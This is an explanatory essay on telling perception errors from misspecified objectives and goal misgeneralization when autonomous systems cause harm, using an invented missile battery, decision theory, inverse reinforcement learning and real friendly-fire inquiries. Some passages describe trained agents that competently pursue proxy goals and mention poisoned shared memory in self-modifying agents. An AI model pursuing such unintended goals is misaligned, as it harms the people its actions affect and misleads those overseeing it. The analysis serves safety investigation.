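# Telling perception errors apart from misspecified objectives in autonomous system incidents

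## Three explanations for the same harmful act

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a software agent that operates a computer on someone's behalf, senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person directing each one. When such a system does harm, its estimate of the situation may have been wrong, or the estimate may have been right and the goal or rule that turned it into action may have been at fault. The harmful act can look identical either way, but engineers repair these faults differently, and each fault supports different predictions about what the system will do next.

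In an invented case, an automated air-defence battery (a radar and missile launchers under computer control) guards an airfield in wartime. A friendly aircraft returns from a mission and starts its descent towards the runway. The battery launches an interceptor and destroys the aircraft.

Perhaps the software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The rules called for fire at missiles, and nothing was wrong with the rules.

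Or perhaps the software estimated a 4 per cent chance that the object was a missile, and this was a fair estimate, because about four in a hundred objects that look like this one on radar are missiles. (All figures for the battery are invented.) But the designers had judged a missed missile to be so much worse than a wrongful shot that their rules required firing whenever the estimated chance was above 1 per cent.

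Perhaps the designers trained a controller in simulation instead of writing a firing rule. They rewarded it for each missile destroyed and penalized it for each friendly aircraft hit, and these incentives matched exactly what they wanted. But only missiles flew fast and downwards in the simulation, so the controller learned to fire at anything fast and descending.

Someone watching from the airfield would see the same launch in all three cases. Official accounts can be just as unspecific, whether or not automation was involved. When one US aircraft shot down another, an F-16, in the Middle East in December 2026, the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026). That phrase would fit any of the three explanations for the battery's launch.

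### From radar echo to launch

The explanations differ in where the fault lies in the steps that lead to a launch. Bode and Watts (2021) describe these steps in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a survey of 28 air-defence systems. First, a search radar picks up an echo from an object. The computer then works out the object's trajectory and velocity, which help it classify the object as a missile, an aircraft or something else. It also checks whether the object is inside the zones where the battery may fire, which depend on the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft identifies itself by replying to a radio challenge.

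For each object, the computer keeps a track, a running record of its position, motion and assigned class. It projects the track forward to predict where the object is heading and where an interceptor could meet it. The next step is the choice to fire or hold. When several targets are in the air, this step also includes setting the order of engagement, which Bode and Watts trace to priorities that people programmed beforehand. The last step is action, when the launcher releases the interceptor.

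In manual mode, an operator must authorise each launch. The invented battery runs in automatic mode, so it fires within its programmed limits unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the US Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes Patriot's automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement.

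If the battery mistook the aircraft for a missile, the error occurred at classification, and every later step worked as designed on a false input. If the 1 per cent rule was to blame, every step up to and including prediction was sound, and the fault was in the choice of action. The trained controller's fault is harder to locate because the controller may be a single neural network that turns radar data into a command to fire or hold, with no separate stages to inspect. The fault appears as a bad choice, but it came from training scenes in which every fast, descending object was a missile.

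Where a fault lies also affects how firmly an investigator can say that anything went wrong. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a paper on driving automation, point out that perception has a ground truth while prediction and planning do not. A good forecast covers a range of plausible futures, only one of which happens, and people can judge a plan only by its quality or its distance from some desired policy. Wreckage can therefore prove that the object was an aircraft and that its label was wrong, but somebody has to supply a standard of comparison before an investigator can say that 1 per cent was too low.

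Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a momentary error at any of these stages is not necessarily dangerous. If a detector misses an obstacle in one camera frame, the car brakes slightly late and can compensate by braking harder, but it will crash if the detector keeps missing the obstacle. Likewise, the danger for the battery is a wrong class that stays on the track from one radar sweep to the next.

Software agents have a similar chain under other names. *Fine-MFA* (2026), a scheme for locating errors in agents that handle both images and text, divides it into observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action and verification. Internal state is roughly equivalent to a radar track, since it carries information from step to step. Goals have no separate stage and fall under reasoning, much as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the wrong ranking of goals under decision-making.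 An error traced to the reasoning stage could therefore come from either bad planning or a bad goal.

### Four kinds of failure

A *perception error* is a wrong estimate of the situation, in which the system misses, misclassifies, mislocates or mispredicts something. The detector that keeps missing an obstacle is an example.

A *misspecified objective* is a goal, cost, rule or threshold in which the designers failed to express what they wanted. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an incomplete rule for following distance as an example. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448.) A car with such a rule may measure the gap to the vehicle ahead perfectly and still drive too close.

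*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when training leaves a system competently pursuing an unintended goal in new conditions, even though the training objective may have been correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to collect apples in a simple grid game while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The reward was correct, but gathering shields had become a *proxy goal*, one that earned the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it in other conditions.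 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the training criterion, the instruction at deployment and the objective that describes the resulting behaviour.

A *capability failure* occurs when the system has the right goal but cannot plan or act well enough to achieve it. Suppose the battery correctly identifies a missile and fires at it, but the interceptor turns too slowly, misses, and hits an aircraft beyond the target.

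Machine learning research often divides failures more coarsely, into failures of goals and failures of capability, and counts perception errors as capability failures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate capability failure in their conference slides with a game whose image contrast has changed, corrupting the agent's observations. Shah and colleagues produce a capability failure by turning an agent's view upside down. This division is too coarse for incident work, because a degraded sensor and a poor planner both count as capability failures but need different repairs.

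### What depends on the answer

A better detector would fix the battery that mistook an aircraft for a missile. It would only partly help the battery with the 1 per cent rule. More accurate estimates would put more friendly aircraft below the threshold, but the battery would still fire on any that stayed above it, so the rule itself needs rewriting. A better detector would not help the trained controller, because it fires on speed and descent whatever the object is. Rewriting the reward would not help either, because the reward was right. The controller needs to be retrained with scenes in which friendly aircraft dive. The apple game supports this remedy, because agents trained on games of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200.

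Fixing the wrong cause can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. A more accurate model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the system's measure of success is biased, it would also let the system plan more competently towards the wrong goal. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies easily to the battery, where a longer-ranged radar would let the trained controller hit friendly aircraft sooner. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents that modify themselves, warns of another kind of misdirected response. It cites a study in which poisoned shared memory was mistaken for a misaligned model. Retraining the model would leave the poisoned memory in place.

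The cause also determines which other situations are now suspect. If it was a perception error, the system may misclassify anything that resembles the aircraft on that radar, and it may also mistake a missile for an aircraft. If it was a bad threshold, every ambiguous track is at risk on every battery that runs the same rule, however good the radar. If it was the trained controller, anything that dives fast is at risk, and the controller might also fail to fire at a missile that approaches slowly and level, a weakness that did not show in the incident.

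*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) recommends restating a failed action as a misjudged variable, so that "caching was wrong" becomes "we underestimated how often the data change". The restated version identifies what to check next time instead of only warning against repeating the act. This is good advice for perception errors, but it would mislead an investigator of the 1 per cent rule. The estimate in that case was sound, and an investigator looking for a misjudged variable would probably end up blaming the radar.

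The scale of future harm also differs, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues examined an agent from earlier research that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert partner it could follow. When they inverted the agent's view, it got stuck, a kind of failure that usually scores about zero. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and ran up a large negative score, even though it could observe the penalties.

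Responsibility for the harm is harder to assign. Responsibility for a faulty detector seems to lie with the people who built and tested it, for a bad rule with whoever wrote and approved it, and for a bad training set with those who chose the scenes and judged them sufficient. But the crews operating the system are closest to the event. After Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Central Command found that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director at battalion level. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. If so, reprimanding the director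 would not change the training that the crews had followed.

### Where the kinds overlap

Perception errors and specification errors overlap more than their definitions suggest. A detector can assign only the classes that someone chose to list. The 2024 study of driving functions describes a highway system that cannot process uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. ISO 21448 accounts for such cases by dividing a system's shortcomings into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe both kinds in an object detector. It has a specification fault if its designers chose too short a range for the roads it would be used on, and a performance fault if it detects too few of the obstacles it should. To a bystander, either fault looks like the car failed to see something.

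The breadth of each class is also a design choice. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as "very broad", and the Tornado's descent met them. An investigator could correctly call the resulting label a perception error, because the aircraft was not a missile, but the software applied its written criteria properly. The criteria are what need fixing, since a more precise radar would have measured the same descent and returned the same class.

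Widening the class of objects that a system labels as missiles has much the same effect as lowering its decision threshold, the probability at which it acts. With either change, the system catches more missiles but also shoots down more aircraft. Designers who fear missing a missile can therefore widen the class, but a later reader may mistake their choice for a fact about flight profiles. If they changed the firing rule instead, the reader could see that they had weighed missed missiles against downed aircraft.

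Perception errors and goal errors are harder to tell apart in learned systems. If the designers had trained a classifier on the same simulated scenes and written the firing rule by hand, the classifier would have labelled anything fast and descending a missile. That would count as a perception error, even though the same gap in the training scenes produced the bad controller. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability and of goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. They argue that reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward, permits a formal distinction between understanding how the environment works and pursuing the right reward. For the battery, the distinction depends on whether a correct estimate existed anywhere in the system at launch. If the controller's internal data distinguished aircraft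 from missiles and it fired anyway, the goal was at fault. It may be hard to determine from a neural network whether its internal data made that distinction.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real settings a wrong goal may often come with a loss of capability. A successful repair also does not always reveal the cause. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to help agents that set their own targets recognise the ones they cannot reach. This change reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization, so an improvement would not show which of the two had been present.

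Several explanations can also be true of one incident. Seck reported in *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) that a Navy investigation into how the service shot down its own jet cited both rushed training and failed equipment. The battery could likewise have two faults. Suppose the radar evidence supported only a 0.5 per cent chance of a missile, a detector fault raised the estimate to 4 per cent, and the rules called for fire above 1 per cent. A sound detector or a 50 per cent threshold would have prevented the firing that day, but the other fault would have remained. An investigator who stopped after finding the detector fault would leave the 1 per cent rule in service.

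## Why the act alone does not reveal its cause

When a battery with a written firing rule launches an interceptor, an observer learns that its estimate exceeded its threshold, but not what either number was. Both could have been high, or both low.

### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that an object is hostile. Let C_w be the cost of wrongly firing at a friendly aircraft and C_m the cost of wrongly holding fire on a missile, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Firing does harm only if the object is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. Holding does harm only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_w is less than p × C_m, which rearranges to:

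p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the ratio of how bad the two errors are. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The 1 per cent rule makes sense only if a missed missile is 99 times as bad as a wrongful shot.

Suppose the radar evidence supports a 0.3 chance that a friendly aircraft is hostile. (This and all other battery figures in this section are invented.) One battery has a faulty estimator that outputs 0.8, so it fires because its threshold is 0.7. Another battery correctly outputs 0.3 but also fires, because its threshold is 0.2.

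A threshold of 0.7 fits penalties of 7 for a wrongful shot and 3 for a missed missile, as might be the case if missiles threatened only an empty runway. The true evidence gives a 0.3 probability of a missile, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 for firing and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for holding. The battery with the faulty estimator should have held, and would have done so with an accurate estimate. A threshold of 0.2 fits penalties of 1 and 4. The expected penalty is then 0.7 for firing and 1.2 for holding, so the battery with the low threshold made the better choice under those penalties. If its designers had wanted penalties of 7 and 3, its objective was misspecified. If they had wanted 1 and 4, nothing malfunctioned, and they had accepted the risk of losing the aircraft.

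An investigator cannot tell from the wreckage of a friendly object whether the system misjudged the probability that it was hostile. When 0.3 is an accurate estimate of that probability, seven in ten such objects are friendly, and when 0.8 is accurate, two in ten still are. To show that 0.8 was wrong, the investigator needs to know what share of objects that looked similar on radar turned out to be hostile.

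### What many encounters add

Analysts can use a long record of encounters, but not a single launch, to measure separately how well a battery tells missiles from aircraft and how readily it fires. The standard tool is signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people perceive when their attention is elsewhere, summarizes the theory. An observer receives noisy evidence, which tends to be stronger when a signal is present, and responds "yes" when the evidence passes a level called the criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for noise alone and one for signal plus noise.

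For the battery, the signal is a missile. The hit rate H is the share of missiles it fires at, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of friendly aircraft it fires at. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c, in the form given in *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions*, is:

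c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the battery is slow to fire, and a negative c means that it is quick to fire. Three invented batteries show how the measures behave:

| Battery | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Low criterion | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Low sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |

The low-criterion battery distinguishes friendly aircraft from missiles as well as the baseline battery does, but it shoots at half of all friendly aircraft because it needs very little evidence to fire. The low-sensitivity battery balances its two kinds of error as the baseline battery does, but it makes more of both because its evidence is poorer.

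One downed aircraft is weak evidence of which of these batteries was responsible. The low-criterion battery is about three times as likely to fire on a friendly aircraft as the baseline battery, but only 1.6 times as likely as the low-sensitivity battery. Over 20 encounters with friendly aircraft, the baseline, low-sensitivity and low-criterion batteries would fire about 3, 6 and 10 times on average. Chance would often shift each count by two, so the baseline and low-sensitivity batteries would still be hard to tell apart. Over 100 encounters, the averages would be 16, 31 and 50, and chance would typically shift each count by four or five, so the difference would be clear.

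The record must also include cases where the target was a missile. A battery that fired at a random half of all targets would have the same false-alarm rate as the low-criterion battery but no sensitivity. An investigator who looked only at friendly-fire cases could not tell the two batteries apart.

At least one published study collected too little data of this kind to support its conclusion. Thorstenson and colleagues concluded that sadness impairs colour perception along the blue–yellow axis. *Does sadness impair color perception?*, a critique of that work, points out that sad participants might instead have become less inclined to press the blue or yellow button. The original experiment had only two trials for each stimulus, far too few to tell which had happened.

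### What the criterion mixes together

It is tempting to read d′ as a measure of perception and c as a measure of the objective. But the criterion also depends on how common the designers think missiles are. A battery that minimizes expected cost should fire when the radar return is at least β times as probable from a missile as from an aircraft, where:

β = (C_w / C_m) × (assumed odds that an object is friendly)

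With two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. The low-criterion battery's figures give a β of about 0.12, or roughly one-eighth. Its designers may have assumed that missiles and friendly aircraft were equally common and judged a missed missile to be eight times as bad as a wrongful shot. Or they may have judged the two errors equally bad and assumed eight missiles for every friendly aircraft. Any two ratios whose product is eight give the same pattern of fire. If most objects near the airfield are friendly, the assumption of eight missiles per aircraft is a wrong estimate of the situation, and therefore a perception error, even though it affects the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged.

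Experiments on people show that beliefs alone can move the criterion. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, participants received cues about how likely a target was to appear. The average criterion was −0.02 after a high-probability cue, 0.42 after a neutral cue and 0.69 after a low-probability cue, with no significant change in sensitivity.

An investigator who knows the base rate can infer the costs behind a criterion only if the decision maker weighs costs and base rates as the formula prescribes, and people do not. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports an experiment in which information about probabilities and information about rewards called for the same shift in criterion. Participants shifted less for rewards, probably because they cared about being accurate as well as about winning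 the most. A hand-written firing rule may follow the formula exactly, but a trained controller is not guaranteed to.

A sensor fault can also look like a low criterion. If a radar overstates the speed of every object by the same amount, missiles and aircraft remain as distinguishable as before, but more aircraft exceed the threshold for firing. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* describes the same problem in animal experiments. When an animal must choose between two responses, a shift in its response curve may come from biased perception or from a biased decision, and a simple task of this kind cannot separate them. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, an earlier version of the study, explains that two experimental conditions can separate them if the experimenter knows how the biases in one relate to those in the other, because this gives two constraints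 for the two unknowns.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The battery makes a single choice between firing and holding. In 2000, Ng and Russell posed the same problem for agents that make long sequences of choices. In their version, called inverse reinforcement learning, the task is to find the reward an agent is maximizing, given its environment and its policy (the action it takes in each state).

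Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. It assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that the observer knows how actions change the state, and that reward depends only on the state. A reward R then fits the policy π exactly when, for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on future reward. The condition means the agent could not expect more total reward by switching to action a at any point. Usually many reward functions satisfy it, and one that is zero everywhere always does.

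Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers different ways of writing the same incentives, such as changing the units of reward or adding the same constant to every state's reward. It also covers the constant reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. No experiment can remove this kind of ambiguity, but it is harmless except in the constant case. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards differ but the agent's behaviour in its environment does not reveal which one it has.

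In their example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may do this because only x is rewarding, or because a square y on the way is also worth something. Moving the walls can reveal that y has value, and another maze can show that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

If the experimenter can create any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. The procedure first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent's preference switches. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only move walls. The best estimate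 from any single maze was off by more than 5 for some square, and the highest reward was 10.

This is encouraging, but the method assumes optimal behaviour, which rules out perception errors. If the agent in the maze could not detect y, it would ignore y in every maze, and the method would assign y no value.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. More observation cannot help identify the reward, because the result holds even when the observer knows the environment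 and what the agent would do in every state.

Choosing the simplest explanation of an act does not reliably reveal its cause. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent has no goal and simply acts as it does. Another is that its only goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. Reversing both the planner and the reward in an explanation also gives another of about the same length. By this measure, describing a battery as aiming to spare friendly aircraft and choosing well is about as simple as describing it as aiming to destroy them and always choosing the option it rates worst.

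The proved part of their argument is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a bad goal from a bad planner. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence such as the number and intricacy of human biases.

Most work in the field avoids this problem by assuming a particular link between reward and behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer can learn under three such assumptions: that the agent is optimal, that it chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, and that it balances reward against randomness in its behaviour. Under either of the last two, the observer can learn how the agent's reward ranks every policy in the observed environment. If the agent is optimal, the observer generally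 learns which policies are best but not how the rest compare.

These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose that 96 per cent of diving objects in a simulation are missiles and 4 per cent are friendly aircraft. A controller that gains 1 point for each missile it hits and loses 1 for each aircraft averages 0.92 points per launch. A controller that gains 0.92 points for hitting any diving object has the same average and behaves the same way. If half of the diving objects were friendly, the first reward would average zero per launch, while the second would still average 0.92. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new environment's dynamics differ from the old in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly will be as far apart as their measure allows. This is a worst-case result. An inferred reward may still transfer well in practice, but fitting the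 old behaviour does not guarantee that it will.

An observer who infers an agent's reward from its behaviour may have the wrong model of the environment the agent is responding to. For a wide class of assumptions about behaviour, even a small error in that model means that optimising the inferred reward may lead to the wrong actions. This problem arises when an agent misperceives its surroundings, because it responds to a world that differs from the one the investigator sees.

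Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's next choice from its past behaviour when its beliefs are partly unknown. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that the observer can see that utility, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it. Under these assumptions, they derive bounds on how strongly the agent could prefer one action to another in a new environment.

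In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different internal models fit everything the observer has seen. If a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at one level, the AI would choose a different treatment depending on which model it has. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the AI's preference for the other one is above zero. The bounds are −0.4 and −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, although both bounds are tighter than the −1 that holds with no data.

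Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's predictions to be slightly wrong, the figures became −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues a proxy goal with no known relation to the observed utility, the figures return to −1. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the bounds. The difficulty for an incident investigator is that assuming grounding and a visible utility settles in advance most of what the investigation is meant to decide.

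### Fixing one unknown to find the other

Economists have long got around this problem by treating either beliefs or rewards as known and solving for the other. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey work on inferring people's motives from sequences of choices in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and show why something must be assumed. By their count, an agent with 10 possible states and two actions has 211 unknown quantities behind its behaviour, covering its rewards, its beliefs about what follows each action and its discount factor, but its choice probabilities provide only 10 numbers from which to infer them.

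Analysts commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies of events. An analyst can then estimate those beliefs from data. To recover the rewards, the analyst also needs a discount factor and another restriction, such as a known reward for one action in each state. In incident work, rational expectations would mean assuming that the system perceived the situation correctly.

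The opposite approach is to treat the reward as known and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. Servers presumably want to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they could then infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people who find it costly to gather information. In a benchmark case without unobserved differences in taste, people's decisions reveal their prior beliefs, including false ones, once an analyst has identified their utilities and cost of attention.

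*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes a procedure that recovers both a decision maker's utilities and its beliefs from its choices. It first recovers the utilities from choices that involve no uncertainty about the state of the world. It then recovers the beliefs by offering bets on the unknown state against alternatives of known value and varying that value. The method assumes expected-utility choice and requires the probability of each choice in every pair of options, which is far more than an incident record contains.

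Even a large set of well-designed choices may not be enough to separate a decision maker's beliefs from its utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested a model of noisy decision makers on simulated choices. Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs and utilities only in combination, so a change in one can offset a change in the other almost exactly. Adding gambles with stated probabilities made the utilities identifiable in principle, but for the same total number of choices, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 per cent. That figure comes from one experimental design, and Helzner leaves open whether better-chosen gambles would narrow the range further.

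### What an investigator can do instead

An investigator therefore has to vary the situation, or else measure the system's estimate or its objective directly.

One well-chosen variation is enough to distinguish the two batteries that fired on the same aircraft. If engineers bypass the estimator and give each firing rule a probability of 0.5, the battery with a threshold of 0.7 will hold fire and the battery with a threshold of 0.2 will fire. Repeating this with other probabilities locates each threshold. Engineers can then replay the same radar return, raising each threshold until the battery stops firing, which reveals its estimate. This follows the logic of *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, but it is much easier with a machine whose parts engineers can operate separately. Engineers can also rerun the whole incident in simulation with one part corrected.

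A variation helps only when the competing explanations predict different actions. Both batteries would launch at a series of obvious missiles, so that test would not distinguish between the explanations.

Where the system allows it, reading the estimate and threshold directly is simpler. If the software recorded its estimate at launch, the log will contain 0.8 or 0.3, and the configuration file will contain the threshold. The investigator then doesn't have to infer both numbers from one action, but still has to establish what the evidence supported and what the designers wanted.

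People can sometimes provide a similar measurement by reporting how confident they were. In *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, participants whose criterion shifted more in response to prior information also tended to shift their confidence more. The correlation was 0.52 when they reported no target and 0.37 when they reported one. Confidence reports therefore give some information about the beliefs behind a decision, but these correlations leave much of the variation between people unexplained.

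### Whether background knowledge is enough

In practice, people infer each other's motives every day, usually without experiments. The investigators of the Tornado's loss did not need to consider whether the Patriot battery had been built to destroy British aircraft. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely make such judgements and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

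A faulty estimator and a low threshold are both ordinary engineering faults, so common sense gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. It does rule out absurd explanations, and it can identify the objective when that objective is simple and publicly known, as a tennis player's is.

The launch itself does not reveal whether a faulty estimator or a low threshold caused it. Suppose that, before the incident, an investigator thought a faulty estimator nine times as likely as a low threshold, because this model of radar had a poor record. Either fault would have caused the battery to fire at this aircraft, so the launch leaves the odds at nine to one, and the investigator's confidence still comes entirely from the radar's record. That record may be a good reason to inspect the estimator first, but if investigators close every such case on those odds, about one in ten batteries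 will go back into service with a new estimator and the same low threshold.

Background knowledge also varies between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Investigators from a radar manufacturer and from an air force might likewise bring different expectations to the same launch. Assumptions that people developed by living among other people may also be a poor guide to a trained controller.

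## What friendly-fire inquiries found about identification and engagement rules

Investigators of real friendly-fire losses can usually read recorded data, test equipment and ask the crew what they believed when they fired. Two such losses have especially detailed public accounts. A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in 2024. Each time, the crew had no friendly identification for the aircraft and mistook it for an incoming missile. To explain each loss, investigators had to find out why the identification was missing and what the engagement rules allowed a crew to do without it.

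### How identification friend or foe works

In IFF, an interrogator at a battery or aboard a ship or aircraft sends a coded radio challenge towards an object that radar has detected. If the object is a friendly aircraft with a working transponder, it sends back a coded radio reply. A computer checks the code, matches the reply to a radar track and marks that track as friendly on the crew's displays.

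The exchange can run in several modes, alone or in parallel. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry lists five, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. US ships and jets now also carry Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three US cruisers, writes that before a cruiser like Gettysburg launches a missile, its combat system automatically challenges the target in Mode 5, and a valid reply blocks the launch.

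A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy should not have the codes, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft may be silent because its transponder has lost power or holds the wrong codes. The shooter's interrogator may also be broken or lack the codes, or the shooter's software may delay a valid reply on its way to the screen. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out that failing to identify an aircraft by IFF is not a sufficient reason to fire. Western procedures call for a pilot to identify the target by eye when other means fail, but a missile crew looking at a radar screen at night cannot do that.

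How much silence should count depends on how often friends fail to reply. In an invented example, 95 per cent of the aircraft approaching an airfield are friendly, and no hostile aircraft can reply. Out of 1,000 aircraft, 50 are hostile and all 50 are silent. If 2 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply, 19 of the 950 friends are silent too, so 50 of the 69 silent aircraft are hostile, or 72 per cent. If 20 per cent of friends fail to reply, 190 of them are silent, and only 50 of the 240 silent aircraft are hostile, or 21 per cent. In general, if h is the share of aircraft that are hostile and f is the share of friends that fail to reply:

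P(hostile, given silence) = h / (h + (1 − h) × f)

A battery with a decision threshold of 0.7 should therefore fire on silence alone when f is 2 per cent, but not once f passes about 2.3 per cent. A crew who believe that f is 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent will put the chance of an enemy at 72 per cent instead of 21. This is a perception error because the crew are wrong about their own side's equipment, even if the radar has measured the aircraft's speed, height and position perfectly.

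Repeating the challenge helps only with some faults. Suppose again that 20 per cent of friends fail to reply. If each failure happens by chance, such as from a garbled signal, only 4 per cent of friends will miss two challenges in a row, and a second silence raises the probability that the aircraft is an enemy from 21 to 57 per cent. If the failures come from broken transponders, the same aircraft stay silent however often the crew ask, and the probability stays at 21 per cent. If the shooter's own interrogator is broken, every aircraft is silent, so silence carries no information and the probability stays at 5 per cent, as it was before the first challenge.

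### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their main task was to protect ground troops, but the rules of engagement also let them fire in self-defence. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

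Patriot had assigned the symbol based on the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the RAF Board of Inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Since the missing reply was one of the criteria, anyone in the battery who treated the symbol and the failed challenge as independent evidence of a missile would have counted the missing reply twice. In the invented example with a 20 per cent failure rate, that mistake would raise the estimated chance of an enemy from 21 per cent to 57 per cent.

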